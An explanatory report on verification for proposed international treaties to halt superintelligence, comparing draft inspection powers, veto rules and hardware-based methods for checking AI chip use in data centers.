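# Inspection and access powers for an international agency monitoring AI computing

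## What inspectors would check under a treaty to halt superintelligence

A treaty to halt superintelligence would commit states not to build AI systems far smarter than people at every mental task, and to stop companies on their territory from building them. Rival governments would not trust each other to comply, so researchers who draft such treaties include an international agency whose inspectors would visit the buildings where companies train and run AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is one such draft, written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that regards superintelligence as a threat to human survival. Nobody has tried this kind of inspection on AI, but inspectors have counted uranium, chemicals and missiles under other treaties for decades. The powers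 states have given them are the best available guide to what an AI agency could expect.

### Why the checks fall on computing

AI improves through more computing and better methods, but only the computing takes up physical space. This computing runs on AI chips, processors that carry out enormous numbers of simple calculations at the same time. People in the field usually measure the capacity of these chips in H100-equivalents, after the H100, a chip from the American company Nvidia. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, according to Scher and colleagues. A leading model needs thousands of them, connected to work as one machine.

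A data center is the building or campus that houses such chips, along with their power supply and cooling. Large ones are easy to spot. *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), from the research organization Epoch AI, puts the capacity of the largest at about 1,037 megawatts in November 2026. For comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. Amazon owns the site, which is in New Carlisle and serves the AI company Anthropic.

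The chips in a data center can either train AI models or run them. A model is a list of numbers called parameters, up to trillions of them. During training, the chips process huge amounts of data and adjust the parameters step by step until the model performs better. Running a model, which engineers call inference, uses the parameters without changing them, for example to answer a question or write a program. A halt like the one Scher and colleagues propose would stop large new training runs but let people keep using existing models. This complicates inspection, because the same chips in the same hall can do both jobs.

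The size of a training run is the total number of arithmetic operations it uses, counted in FLOP (one FLOP is one operation). A FLOP limit caps this total, not a chip's speed, which is measured in FLOP per second. Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP (a one with 24 zeros) and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. They call these numbers guesses, set deliberately low because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous. Companies passed the upper limit some time ago. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and *Power & grid demand*, a web page that republishes Epoch AI's records, lists xAI's Grok 4 at about 5 × 10²⁶, some five hundred times the proposed limit.

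A little arithmetic shows why a limit on FLOP turns into a watch on buildings. An H100 performs at most 989 trillion operations a second in the number format that the draft uses for counting. Sixteen of them, the largest cluster that the draft would leave unmonitored, would need two years at full speed to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. The record site of May 2026, Meta's Prometheus, had about 760,000 H100-equivalents by Epoch AI's count. On paper it could get there in 22 minutes. Real training runs use perhaps half the rated speed, which doubles both figures and changes nothing important: small clusters are too slow to break the ban, and the largest sites are so fast that an inspection twice a year would be no check at all unless something kept a record in between. (The lower limit is leakier. Those sixteen unmonitored chips could pass 10²² FLOP in about a week.)

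The big sites are also growing fast. The computing capacity of the largest one has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge a serious weakness in counting chips. Better methods cut the computing needed to reach a given level of ability by about a factor of three each year. If that went on for five years, a developer could match today's result with less than a two-hundredth of the computing, and a limit that looked strict at signing would be too loose. They propose restricting research into such methods as well, and checking on researchers through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work. Research is much harder to inspect than a warehouse full of servers, but a treaty that didn't restrict it would have to keep lowering its FLOP limits until they covered ordinary computers.

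### Declared sites and hidden ones

Once a state has declared its data centers, the monitoring agency has to find out whether operators use them as declared and whether there are any undeclared ones. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) makes the same division, between unauthorized training runs and unauthorized data centers. Detecting the former and detecting the latter share few tools.

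At a known site, inspectors could compare the chips' serial numbers with the declared inventory, look for signs of tampering and read the chips' activity logs. Operators could hide hardware or falsify the logs. Wasil and colleagues add that a visit would probably not expose a forbidden training run unless the chips kept such logs, since a rack of servers looks the same whatever it is computing.

Analysts begin the search for hidden sites remotely, using satellite pictures, heat, electricity use, customs records, large payments and reports from insiders. Much of this falls under national technical means, the treaty term for a state's own satellites, sensors and other intelligence. A state could try to hide a site by building underground, pumping the heat into a lake, or spreading its chips over many small buildings.

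Epoch AI's work offers a rough test of how well the search would work, because its staff look for data centers using public material such as company announcements, permits, satellite images and occasionally drone or thermal images. They often infer a site's power from visible cooling equipment. They estimate that about 80% of their estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, which is good accuracy without access to the sites. But they find sites below 100 megawatts much harder to locate. *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* reports that the 13 large American sites in Epoch AI's database held only about 15% of the computing capacity that chipmakers had delivered worldwide.

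A 100-megawatt site holds tens of thousands of chips, while the draft would require a state to declare a cluster of seventeen H100s. Intelligence agencies have better tools than Epoch AI for finding undeclared clusters, and sales records from the few companies that make these chips would help, but the difference in size is very large. Success at declared sites cannot make up for failure to find undeclared ones, because a state could give inspectors full access to every site it declared and do its forbidden training elsewhere.

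### What inspectors are allowed to do

Most of the vocabulary for inspection powers comes from two organizations. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert nuclear material from peaceful uses to weapons. Its inspectors visit nuclear sites, examine numbered seals that show whether anyone has opened a container, and use satellite images to plan their visits. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) oversees the treaty that bans chemical weapons. Its inspectors tour plants that make toxic chemicals or their ingredients, check records, and inspect more intensively where the chemicals are more dangerous.

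Both systems begin with a declaration, a state's formal report of the sites, equipment and activities that the treaty covers. Like a tax return, it gives the authorities specific claims to check and makes an omission an offense in itself.

A routine inspection is a scheduled visit to check a declared site against its declaration, and it does not imply suspicion. Inspectors announce a short-notice inspection hours ahead instead of weeks, so the operator has little time to change what they will see. For example, a restaurant given two hours' notice of a health inspection will show the inspector roughly the kitchen that its customers get.

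A challenge inspection can go to any site, declared or not, when a treaty member suspects a violation. It is like a city sending an inspector to a house after a neighbor reports building work without a permit. Challenge inspections usually come at short notice, so they are easy to confuse with surprise inspections of declared data centers, but those don't give inspectors access to undeclared ones.

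Any of these visits can be subject to managed access, which means inspectors enter under agreed limits, such as covered equipment or closed rooms, that protect secrets unrelated to the treaty. An accountant who checks a clinic's bills with the patients' names blacked out works under the same kind of limit. For AI, Wasil and colleagues imagine inspectors learning enough to rule out a forbidden training run but not enough to tell what the chips are working on.

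One of the main disputes in the field is whether inspections can provide enough assurance without revealing too much. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) argues that any extra assurance may also reveal strategically valuable information, and that better AI makes this worse because inspectors with good analytical software can deduce more from the same records. A state that fears this will cover more equipment, which will make the other side less reassured and lead it to ask for more access.

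The last power is permanent presence. A resident inspector works at or beside the site all the time, as government meat inspectors do in American slaughterhouses. Portal monitoring is a narrower form in which inspectors constantly watch what enters and leaves but cannot walk freely around inside. START I, the 1991 missile treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, provided for continuous monitoring of certain facilities. Permanent presence is attractive because a large data center can do so much computing in an afternoon, and Scher and colleagues would give inspectors ongoing physical access to the chips at first.

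### Five questions to ask of any inspection power

The name of a power says little about its strength. If a state can put off a "challenge inspection" for a month, it is a weaker tool than a routine visit with two hours' warning. Five details settle the matter, and they are the basis for comparing the nuclear, chemical and missile cases with the AI drafts:

1. Who can trigger it? This may be the agency's own staff, any member state, or only a vote of the members. There may also be a quota: New START, the 2010 treaty between the United States and Russia, allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year.
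2. Who can block it? The inspected state may have a right to object, or a council may be able to call the visit off.
3. How much notice does the state get? Days may be harmless if the evidence is a reactor. An operator can stop a computation and delete its logs in hours.
4. What may inspectors see? They may get the whole building or a single corridor, and they may or may not get the logs, the staff and the chips.
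5. What follows if the state refuses?

The restaurant inspector does well on all five. The city decides when to send her, the owner has no practical way to stop her, she can arrive unannounced, she can open every refrigerator, and if the owner locks her out, the city shuts the restaurant down. International inspectors seldom have comparable enforcement behind them, because no authority has the power over states that a city has over a restaurant. When a government refuses an inspection, other governments must decide how to respond, and they may well disagree.

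Technical experts can advise on these details, but governments settle them by bargaining. Daley recalls the early 1963 talks on a complete nuclear test ban, when the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so some inspections were necessary, but the science did not determine how many. Each number reflected how much doubt a government would accept and how much spying it would tolerate. The two sides never agreed on a number, and they had other differences too. The treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests, the only kind that would have required inspectors.

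Daley then sketches a US-Chinese agreement on AI that is milder than a halt. Each side would declare its large training runs in advance, and a joint secretariat would compare records of chip use with chip inventories and request managed access if the evidence pointed to a violation. The arrangement depends on whether the other side may decline such a request.

### No AI treaty gives anyone these powers

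No treaty to halt AI development is in force, and no international body has a right to inspect a data center. Scher and colleagues say the political will for their proposed agreement does not exist.

Governments have moved a little toward international verification. In September 2026, leaders and ministers from 21 countries, together with the European Commission, signed a joint appeal asking UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could, among other things, "enable verification" (President of the Republic of Finland, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, 2026). This is far short of an agreement to create such an institution, and neither the United States nor China had signed the appeal, according to Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026). Speaking at the UN that same week, President Trump opposed all international regulation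 of AI (AFP, *Trump rejects international regulation of AI*, 2026).

The Paris Call of 9 November 2026, whose signers include companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, creates no right of inspection. The version in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which lists nine governments, mentions "verification" once, among the matters on which the signers want quick results. The version in Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), which lists only six, does not have the word in that sentence. The closest provision to access is a promise by developers to support outside evaluation of their models "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". Such evaluators test how a model behaves. They do not count chips or look for undeclared buildings, and the declaration mentions neither chips nor data centers.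 Oversight stays with national authorities. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the call lacks teeth. France, Japan and the United Kingdom signed in Paris after staying out of the September appeal. The United States and China, where most of the leading AI developers work, are on neither list.

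## The inspection powers written into draft halt treaties

Scher and colleagues' draft agreement, published in November 2025, sets out inspection powers article by article, so readers can check who could use each power and who could stop it. Its fifteen articles come with notes that explain the reasons for them and identify older treaties with similar provisions. Scher and colleagues caution that such precedents show that a measure is feasible but not whether it would be effective. Many of the details would go into annexes that nobody has written yet.

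Two bodies would run the agreement. An Executive Council, with only the United States and China as initial members, would set policy and need unanimous agreement for its own actions. The monitoring agency, which the draft calls the Coalition Technical Body, would collect declarations, set technical rules and coordinate inspections. Either government could veto the agency's decisions, so it could use its powers only in ways that both would tolerate.

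### What states would declare

Each state would have 120 days after the agreement takes effect to find all its covered chip clusters (sets of linked chips totaling more than 16 H100-equivalents), bring them into declared facilities and give the agency a register of them. The register would list each cluster's location, the number and type of its chips, any available serial numbers, and how the chips are connected. States would update it at least every 90 days. Companies would keep their chips, and large data centers could stay where they are, but owners of small clusters might have to move them into a monitored building and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do.

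A quarterly register goes out of date between updates, so the draft also controls the movement of AI chips. A state would tell the agency about any planned transfer 14 days ahead, wait for its approval and let inspectors watch. In an emergency, the state could move the chips first and report afterwards. Broken chips would count as working ones until the agency had certified their destruction, because otherwise a state could easily explain missing chips by saying they had burned out.

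The 120-day deadline fits badly with the authors' own timetable for finding chips. In an appendix, they set deadlines by the size of the cluster, and these roughly match the time a cluster of that size would need to break the ban on training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP:

| H100-equivalents in the cluster | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Deadline for registering it | How hard the authors expect it to be to find |
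|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Day 1 | Easy |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Day 1 | Probably fairly easy |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 | Unclear |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 | Quite difficult below this size |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 | Challenging |

Authorities would still be tracking down clusters of 16 to 100 chips long after the register was due. Owners are expected to have reported even these by day 100, but an owner with something to hide won't report.

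The draft requires declared facilities to be open to physical inspection, which might mean that a team can reach any of them within 12 hours from an airport with scheduled international flights. This 12-hour limit restricts where a state may put its data centers and does not entitle inspectors to arrive 12 hours after requesting a visit.

### Inspectors inside declared data centers

The strongest power in the draft applies before a training run begins. For any run above 10²² FLOP, the state would have to show the agency the training code and data and estimate the run's size. Inspectors representing the United States and China, both on site, would have to approve the run in writing. They would check that the code used only methods on an approved list, and either country's inspectors could refuse the run or demand changes. Once training started, the agency could ask for copies of the unfinished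 model and order a pause if its abilities looked worrying.

This would apply worldwide, so a university in Brazil that wanted to train a model for a week on a few dozen H100s would need an American and a Chinese official to come and sign off on it. The draft sets no deadline for the officials and gives the university no way to appeal. The agency could presume approval for whole categories, such as medical technology or self-driving cars, and it would probably have to, because the limit is so low that ordinary research groups would regularly cross it.

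Inspectors could not take away data or storage devices. They would still read a rival's training code on site, and the agency would tell both governments what it knew about declared runs.

For chips already in use, states would accept "continuous on-site verification of total chip usage". The possible methods include inspectors stationed at the site, tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, features built into the chips, and rerunning declared computations to check the results. If the agency judged that these methods gave too little assurance, the operator would have to switch the chips off, and inspectors would verify that they stayed off. An operator who obstructed inspectors at a declared site would therefore lose the use of its hardware. This would put inspectors in a stronger position than they usually have, though a Council member could still veto the agency's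 judgment about that member's own sites.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a review of ways to check what AI chips are doing, rates physical inspection as ready for use today but labor-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring. Scher and colleagues would still start with people on site, because they think chip owners could get around today's remote monitoring.

Military and intelligence sites would get lighter inspections. The agency would adjust its methods to how sensitive a facility is and how likely it is to be used for AI. At more sensitive sites, automated checks might replace some of the foreign inspectors' physical access. The authors explain that armies and spy agencies may not want any monitoring of their computers, which can exceed 16 H100-equivalents even when they have nothing to do with AI. They acknowledge that unequal treatment might look unfair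 and hurt the agreement. In their notes on whistleblowers, they add that states may be unable to gather intelligence on what their rivals do inside military facilities. A government planning to cheat would therefore presumably notice that the most lightly inspected sites are also the hardest to watch from outside.

The draft would also let American and Chinese officials check its ban on some kinds of AI research by interviewing researchers who used to work on restricted topics or now work on closely related ones. Officials could monitor where these researchers work and place auditors inside high-risk organizations, such as former AI companies. The number of people involved looks manageable, since Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical.

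Interviews have an obvious weakness because the researcher's home state could oversee them "to ensure no misconduct". A Chinese engineer is unlikely to describe a secret Chinese project with a Chinese official in the room, and an American with a security clearance would be in much the same position. The draft also provides confidential reporting channels, bans retaliation, and offers asylum to whistleblowers and their families. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) catalogs 28 possible ways to check a research ban but does not settle what research should be banned, which an auditor would need to know before starting work.

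### The challenge inspection clause

These visits all concern sites a state has declared or people it has identified. For undeclared sites, the draft has a challenge inspection clause modeled on the one in the Chemical Weapons Convention. The clause could be used, for example, if American analysts suspected that a warehouse in China held 2,000 undeclared H100s, enough to reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about six days.

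The United States would ask the Executive Council for an inspection, though the Council could also act without a request, based on the agency's analysis. An inspection would require "credible information about dangerous AI activities", a standard the draft doesn't define. The Council could ask for more information or drop the matter. If it called for an inspection, China would have 24 hours to let the team in. In the meantime, officials from a member state could watch the warehouse and inspect any people or vehicles leaving it.

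China and the United States would both have to approve the inspectors, and the agency would keep lists of acceptable people. The inspectors would have to protect China's secrets and give the Council only information relevant to the agreement. No country would have to accept more than 20 challenge inspections a year unless the Council changed that limit.

Inspectors who give a day's warning will probably still find the chips. H100s are usually installed eight to a server, and an operator could not move 250 servers through a watched gate unnoticed. But the operator could use that day to erase the logs and send the finished model out over a network cable, which would prevent inspectors from establishing what the chips were doing. This matters less under this agreement because an undeclared cluster of that size is a violation whatever it has computed.

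The annual limit may be a tighter constraint than the time limit. To find hidden data centers, the paper suggests investigating every site with unusually high power use, and it mentions sending inspectors to all aluminum smelters to check that none has become a data center. If each visit counted as a challenge inspection, smelters alone could use up a large industrial country's 20 inspections for the year. The draft also promises inspectors "timely access to relevant facilities" while states are gathering their chips together. That might cover some of these visits, but the draft does not define "timely" or "relevant".

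The clause also does not list what inspectors may do once inside, such as opening servers, copying logs or questioning staff. A state could stall an inspection by objecting to every name on the list of inspectors. Refusing entry carries no penalty of its own, so the general article on disputes would apply. Under that article, the Council could find a violation and then require more monitoring, demand that the state give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend the use of force.

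All of this depends on the Council, whose two members in the example are the United States and China. A challenge inspection needs consensus, so China could block one by voting no. Doing so would not be a violation, because the 24 hours would never start. The United States could do the same. On the draft's wording, a finding that a member has broken the agreement also needs consensus, so the accused member could block that too. Either member could also protect a friendly country. If the warehouse were in Malaysia, Malaysia would have no vote, but an objection from the United States or China would keep the inspectors out.

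### How the two published versions differ

The veto was not in the first version. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from the website If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, accompanies a 2025 book of that name by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Its authors describe themselves as no experts in international law. Most of the text matches the later paper nearly word for word, including the 24 hours, the 20 inspections a year and the joint approval of inspectors. The differences are mainly about who decides:

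| | Web draft | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Council | 15 members: the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states | The United States and China at first; others may join |
| Approving a challenge inspection | Majority of the Council | Consensus of the Council |
| Who carries it out | Officials of the agency | Inspectors from agreed lists |
| Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | The agency reviews them; 30 days without a reply counts as approval, unless it asks for more time | American and Chinese inspectors on site must approve in writing |
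| Chip transfers | The agency must have a chance to observe | The agency must also approve |
| Information about declared training runs | Stays with the agency unless it finds a violation | Goes to the United States and China |
| Interviews with researchers | By the agency | By the United States and China |

Under the majority rule, eight votes would be enough to send inspectors into any member state. The United States and China could be outvoted, as could all five permanent members of the Security Council if the ten elected states voted together. No government could block an inspection by its vote alone, but the web draft also has a weakness here, because the inspected state would still have a say over who came.

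The later version is stricter for companies and smaller countries. A developer can no longer wait out the 30 days, although the earlier version already let the agency extend them without limit and left the state no remedy except an appeal. The agency also now shares what it learns about a training run. The later version is much more lenient toward the two leading powers, because each now holds a veto.

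Scher and colleagues defend the change as realistic. They argue that no agreement would work without both countries, that both will have an outsized say in it whatever its terms, and that powerful states will join only if doing so serves their security and economic interests. They therefore centralize as little as possible and leave most of the checking to the two governments, which would sacrifice "the smallest amount of autonomy". The US Senate does seem unlikely to ratify a treaty that lets eight foreign governments send inspectors into an American data center over Washington's objection.

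MIRI, the institute of Scher and colleagues, kept this design in its *Summary* of the agreement, published in May 2026. The Council still acts by unanimous consensus and consists of the United States and China "initially and perhaps ultimately". Inspectors from both countries still approve training runs on site. The summary describes challenge inspections as visits to "covered facilities", which sounds narrower than the agreement's "suspected sites", but this is probably loose wording in a short text. A version of the paper appeared in the proceedings of the IASEAI conference in July 2026 with its abstract unchanged.

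### Can the two governments' own checks replace a blocked inspection?

The paper proposes independent verification instead of a majority vote. The United States and China would each judge for itself whether others were complying, building on the work of its intelligence services. The agency would have to give both countries everything it received or produced, including registers, monitoring data and inspection results. All states would promise not to interfere with each other's satellites and other national technical means, or deliberately conceal things from them.

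American inspectors would already be in China's declared data centers, and Chinese inspectors in America's, with the power to refuse any large training run, so neither side would need a challenge inspection to get in. Each side could probably rely on its satellites to find a hidden site with 100,000 chips.

The evidence is thinner for smaller facilities. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence services can probably find data centers down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, uses the same figure and acknowledges that it rests on a single analysis. That analysis shows that detection is possible at this scale, but it does not establish the smallest facility that could be found. The survey also lists active concealment among the topics it has not investigated enough. A hidden cluster of 5,000 H100-equivalents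 could pass 10²⁴ FLOP in under three days.

A hot building with a large power line, spotted by satellite, might be a secret data center or an ordinary factory. In their appendix on finding chips, Scher and colleagues write that once a site comes under suspicion, people need to go in and confirm whether the chips are there. This undercuts their own answer to the veto, which is to rely on independent intelligence, because the suspect may block the inspection that could confirm or dispel the suspicion.

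A fair objection is that a large state could block an inspection under either draft. If the web draft were in force and nine members of the Council voted to inspect a warehouse in China, China could still lock the gate, and inspectors could not force it open. On this view, the paper's veto only formalizes a power that large states already have, and the web draft's majority rule only appears to remove it.

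The reply is right about the gate, but it ignores what happens after a refusal. Under the majority rule, a state that locked out inspectors would be openly breaking the treaty. Other governments could act on that breach without having to trust American intelligence. Under the paper's rule, a state can refuse inspectors and still comply with the treaty. The accuser is left with satellite pictures that it may be unwilling to publish, and other countries have to decide whom to believe. That seems a real loss, and it concerns the two countries whose secret projects would worry the world most.

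If China blocked an inspection, the United States could respond by having its inspectors refuse to sign off on any new Chinese training run above 10²² FLOP. It could also use its Council seat to veto Chinese chip transfers. China could do the same in return, which would soon halt permitted AI work in both countries, but neither would be using military force. The draft does not describe these powers as a sanction, but they follow from its wording and may be the best remedy it contains.

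If there is "credible evidence" that someone is trying to build superintelligence in violation of the agreement, any member could take what the draft calls protective actions. Trade sanctions, asset restrictions and visa bans would normally come first, followed by cyberattacks, the seizure of chips and military strikes on data centers. The state that acts would judge the evidence itself, and the Council would review the action, possibly after the fact. Inspections can expose violations, but they also let a wrongly suspected government clear itself and end the matter by admitting inspectors. With the veto in place, both powers would have to agree to the visit unless the accused state invited the inspectors itself.

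A state that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice and, during that time, let the other parties supervise the removal or destruction of its covered clusters. The paper reports finding no withdrawal terms this strict in older treaties.

### Proposals that put inspection off

Miotti and Wasil (2023) asked for less in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, which proposed the same upper limit, 10²⁴ FLOP. States would report how much advanced hardware they had in large concentrations, and where. They would also accept in principle that somebody must be able to check these reports and look for secret facilities. But the treaty itself would not provide for inspections. Its members would recognize the need for a protocol that lets independent evaluators investigate inside their borders, and would promise to negotiate one in good faith. They would also leave the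 international agency to later talks.

Nuclear inspections began in a similar way. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 left the details to separate agreements between each country and the IAEA. A government could sign the compute cap before deciding whether to admit inspectors to its data centers, which makes signing easier but postpones the argument over access. Members would report suspected violations to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China each have a veto, as do Russia, France and the United Kingdom. Here too, a suspected violator could vote on its own case.

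*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes an agency that would promote advanced AI as well as monitor it, as the IAEA does with nuclear energy. It does not seek a halt. The plan has five phases, which begin with safety tests of new models by government institutes and end with trial inspections of data centers. Inspectors would visit only the largest clusters. They might check a few randomly chosen chips or racks, only to see whether anyone had tampered with the equipment that allows remote monitoring, and would rely on that equipment's records for the rest.

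Belfield keeps the visits narrow because he expects resistance. In the 1990s, the American pharmaceutical industry lobbied against inspections under the treaty banning biological weapons because it feared losing trade secrets. Belfield also points out that the IAEA agreed on its model for inspections only in the early 1970s, thirteen years after it was founded. AI has moved much faster than nuclear power did, so that precedent is discouraging for anyone who wants a halt.

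Belfield thinks his agency would more likely consist of American allies, without China. He cites hostility between the United States and China, Chinese objections to American limits on chip exports, and fears of Chinese espionage. Members would have a strong reason to let inspectors in, because only states that met the agency's standards could import the most advanced chips. This incentive might work well on a country that depends on imports, but it offers nothing to the United States, whose companies design most of the chips. Without China, the agency would also leave unchecked one of the two countries that a halt is mainly about.

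Scher and colleagues do not expect governments to adopt their full agreement at once either. They sketch a hypothetical path in stages. At first, the United States and China would track their own chips and share limited information. Later, they would exchange confidential annual reports that include the locations and capacities of data centers, and tell each other about large training runs in advance. They would test ways of checking how chips are used only in the third stage, and the inspection powers would arrive with the full agreement in the fourth. The people who have thought about inspection in most detail therefore agree with Belfield about the order of steps, though not about the final goal.

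### The costs and obstacles that the authors concede

Scher and colleagues list several drawbacks of their plan. It would give up benefits that more capable AI could bring, burden industry and financial markets, and end the American lead in AI. Verification might leak sensitive information. Concentrating AI hardware in a few places and tracking researchers would also create tools that an authoritarian government could abuse. Scher and colleagues reply that a race to superintelligence carries a larger risk of this kind, because one company or government could end up with unrivaled power. They suggest limiting abuse by defining inspectors' authority narrowly and placing it under the control of several states.

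They also call it a significant challenge to give one country justified confidence that another has no secret project on undeclared hardware. They estimate that smugglers have probably already brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. Even the low figure is more than 6,000 times the size of the largest cluster that the draft would leave unmonitored. Some of those chips are surely in data centers that China would declare, but sales records, one of the main tools for finding the rest, are least reliable for smuggled chips.

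Another difficulty is that the draft lets states keep their chips, so a government that expelled the inspectors could start training the same day. Destroying the chips and the factories that make them would delay training by perhaps a decade or more. The draft rejects this option because people would also lose the use of existing AI. It relies instead on inspection and the threat of enforcement to deter governments from trying.

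The plan also assumes that the main danger lies in training new models. Inspectors would find it much harder to tell whether an existing model was doing something dangerous, such as research toward a more powerful successor, than whether a new one was being trained. In August 2025 the authors judged that existing models did not obviously seem capable of advancing superintelligence research much, which made the inspectors' job easier. Models have improved a great deal since then. If inspectors also had to check what existing models were working on, they would need far more intrusive access than the draft provides. The authors warn that such checks might become very expensive or even impossible.

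Legal, commercial and sovereignty problems may constrain inspectors before technical limits do, according to the limitations section of *How to Catch a GPU*. *How to Catch a GPU* treats verification as a technical question and does not cover how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement.

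## What inspectors could learn from hardware, firmware and workload records

What inspectors can learn about a data center's chips and their use depends on how deep their access goes. With access to the hardware alone, they can count chips, read serial numbers, follow cables, check power and cooling, and seal equipment. A deeper inspection adds the firmware (the low-level software that controls how a chip or server runs and what it reports) and the settings that join the chips into one machine. The deepest inspection adds workload records (logs of which computations ran on which chips, when and for whom), the code behind them, and the right to rerun a sample. Scher and colleagues list methods from all three levels in their draft agreement. Deeper access lets inspectors answer more of their questions, but it also puts more of the operator's secrets at risk.

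### Hardware alone

Inspectors can count chips without new technology. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes an inspection in which inspectors count the chips and install security cameras to detect any that are removed. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organization RAND, proposes that inspectors also check the building. The IAEA compares nuclear plants with their declared designs, partly by visiting during construction, to check for hidden rooms or pipes. Inspectors could look for hidden server rooms in the same way.

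Inspectors can do some of this over a video link. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) includes remote walkthroughs, in which an auditor tells people at the site where to go and what to show, and rates them as relatively established but relatively invasive. Remote walkthroughs seem better suited to checking on a customer in a friendly country than on a rival government.

Inspectors could count the chips at a site and multiply by their speed to find the most computing the chips could do, but this wouldn't show what the chips had actually done.

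Inspectors can learn a little more from the cabling. Chips that train a model together must constantly exchange the adjustments they are making to it, so they need very fast links, which *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) identifies as an important place to check. Chips that run a finished model mostly send out text, which needs very little bandwidth. Scher and Thiergart therefore suggest restricting the links, so that a group of 128 chips could keep fast connections among themselves but have only a slow one to everything else, enough for text but too little for training with other groups. Inspectors could confirm this by examining the equipment, without seeing any code. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, an online post, estimates that with a year's lead time governments could securely limit such connections to as little as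 100 kilobits a second, about twice the speed of a dial-up modem.

Electricity use is another outward sign. Wasil and colleagues note that a site's total energy use gives a rough estimate of its computing, probably good enough to detect only large violations. The pattern of use may reveal more, because training proceeds in repeated steps that make the power draw rise and fall regularly. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) models a training run in which this happens 0.9 times a second, while inference shows no such cycle. However, a building's electrical equipment can filter out the cycle before it reaches the meter. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) moves the sensor to the chip, with measurements from an Nvidia H200. That is closer to what inspectors need, but a test on one chip does not show that the method would work in a hall of 100,000. Scher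 and Thiergart expect that a well-resourced state could probably defeat attempts to identify workloads from power use alone.

Hardware checks expose the fewest secrets. A rival learns how much computing power a state has, where it is and which chips it managed to buy, but sees no customer data or model weights (the parameters that make up a model). Baker and colleagues consider the concern that a rival could use a list of data centers to choose military targets, and note that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were.

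### What a chip count or a late visit can miss

The time a cluster needs for a training run is the size of the run divided by the number of chips and their useful speed. An H100 can perform 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, a compact format that trades precision for speed. Suppose training uses half of that, a share that Baker and colleagues describe as common. Each chip then does about 990 trillion useful operations a second. Sixteen chips do about 1.6 × 10¹⁶, so they need 632,000 seconds, or 7.3 days, to reach 10²² FLOP. The same sum for larger clusters gives:

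| H100s | Time to 10²² FLOP (approval required) | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP (banned above this) |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7.3 days | 2 years |
| 130 | 22 hours | 90 days |
| 490 | 6 hours | 24 days |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours |

The draft agreement lets states go 90 days between updates of their chip registers. In that time, 130 chips could complete a run large enough to be banned. About 490 chips, or some 60 servers, could complete the same run in 24 days, the time the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran allowed for settling a dispute over access. Ten thousand chips could complete it in a little over a day.

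Counting chips and checking seals would not reveal that someone had diverted a day of a data center's computing, because the chips would all still be in the right racks with their seals intact. Diverting a kilogram of uranium, by contrast, leaves the inventory a kilogram short.

The problem is worse at large sites, where a forbidden run can be a tiny part of the activity. At a site with 100,000 H100s, a run that reached 10²⁴ FLOP over 90 days would use 0.13% of the capacity. Baker and colleagues mention that the speed of Meta's Llama 3 training varied by 1 to 2% with the time of day. A meter on the main power line would be unlikely to detect a change a tenth that size. Meters on individual servers would do better, but they would mostly show that the servers were busy, which is normal at a commercial data center.

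By the same arithmetic, a group of 128 chips cut off from all the others could still reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about three months, which complicates the plan to restrict cabling. Under limits as low as the draft's, the groups would have to be much smaller, or inspectors would need some other check on what happened inside them. Regularly wiping the chips' memory would interrupt a long run, but *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* rates this as possibly impractical because a reliable wipe must erase more than 99.99% of the memory on a rack.

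Inspectors therefore need records made at the time that the operator can't secretly change later. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from the United Nations' science advisers, lists audit trails that are hard to falsify as one of four ways to verify what AI developers do. With such a trail, inspectors can investigate activity that took place weeks before they arrived.

### Firmware and configuration

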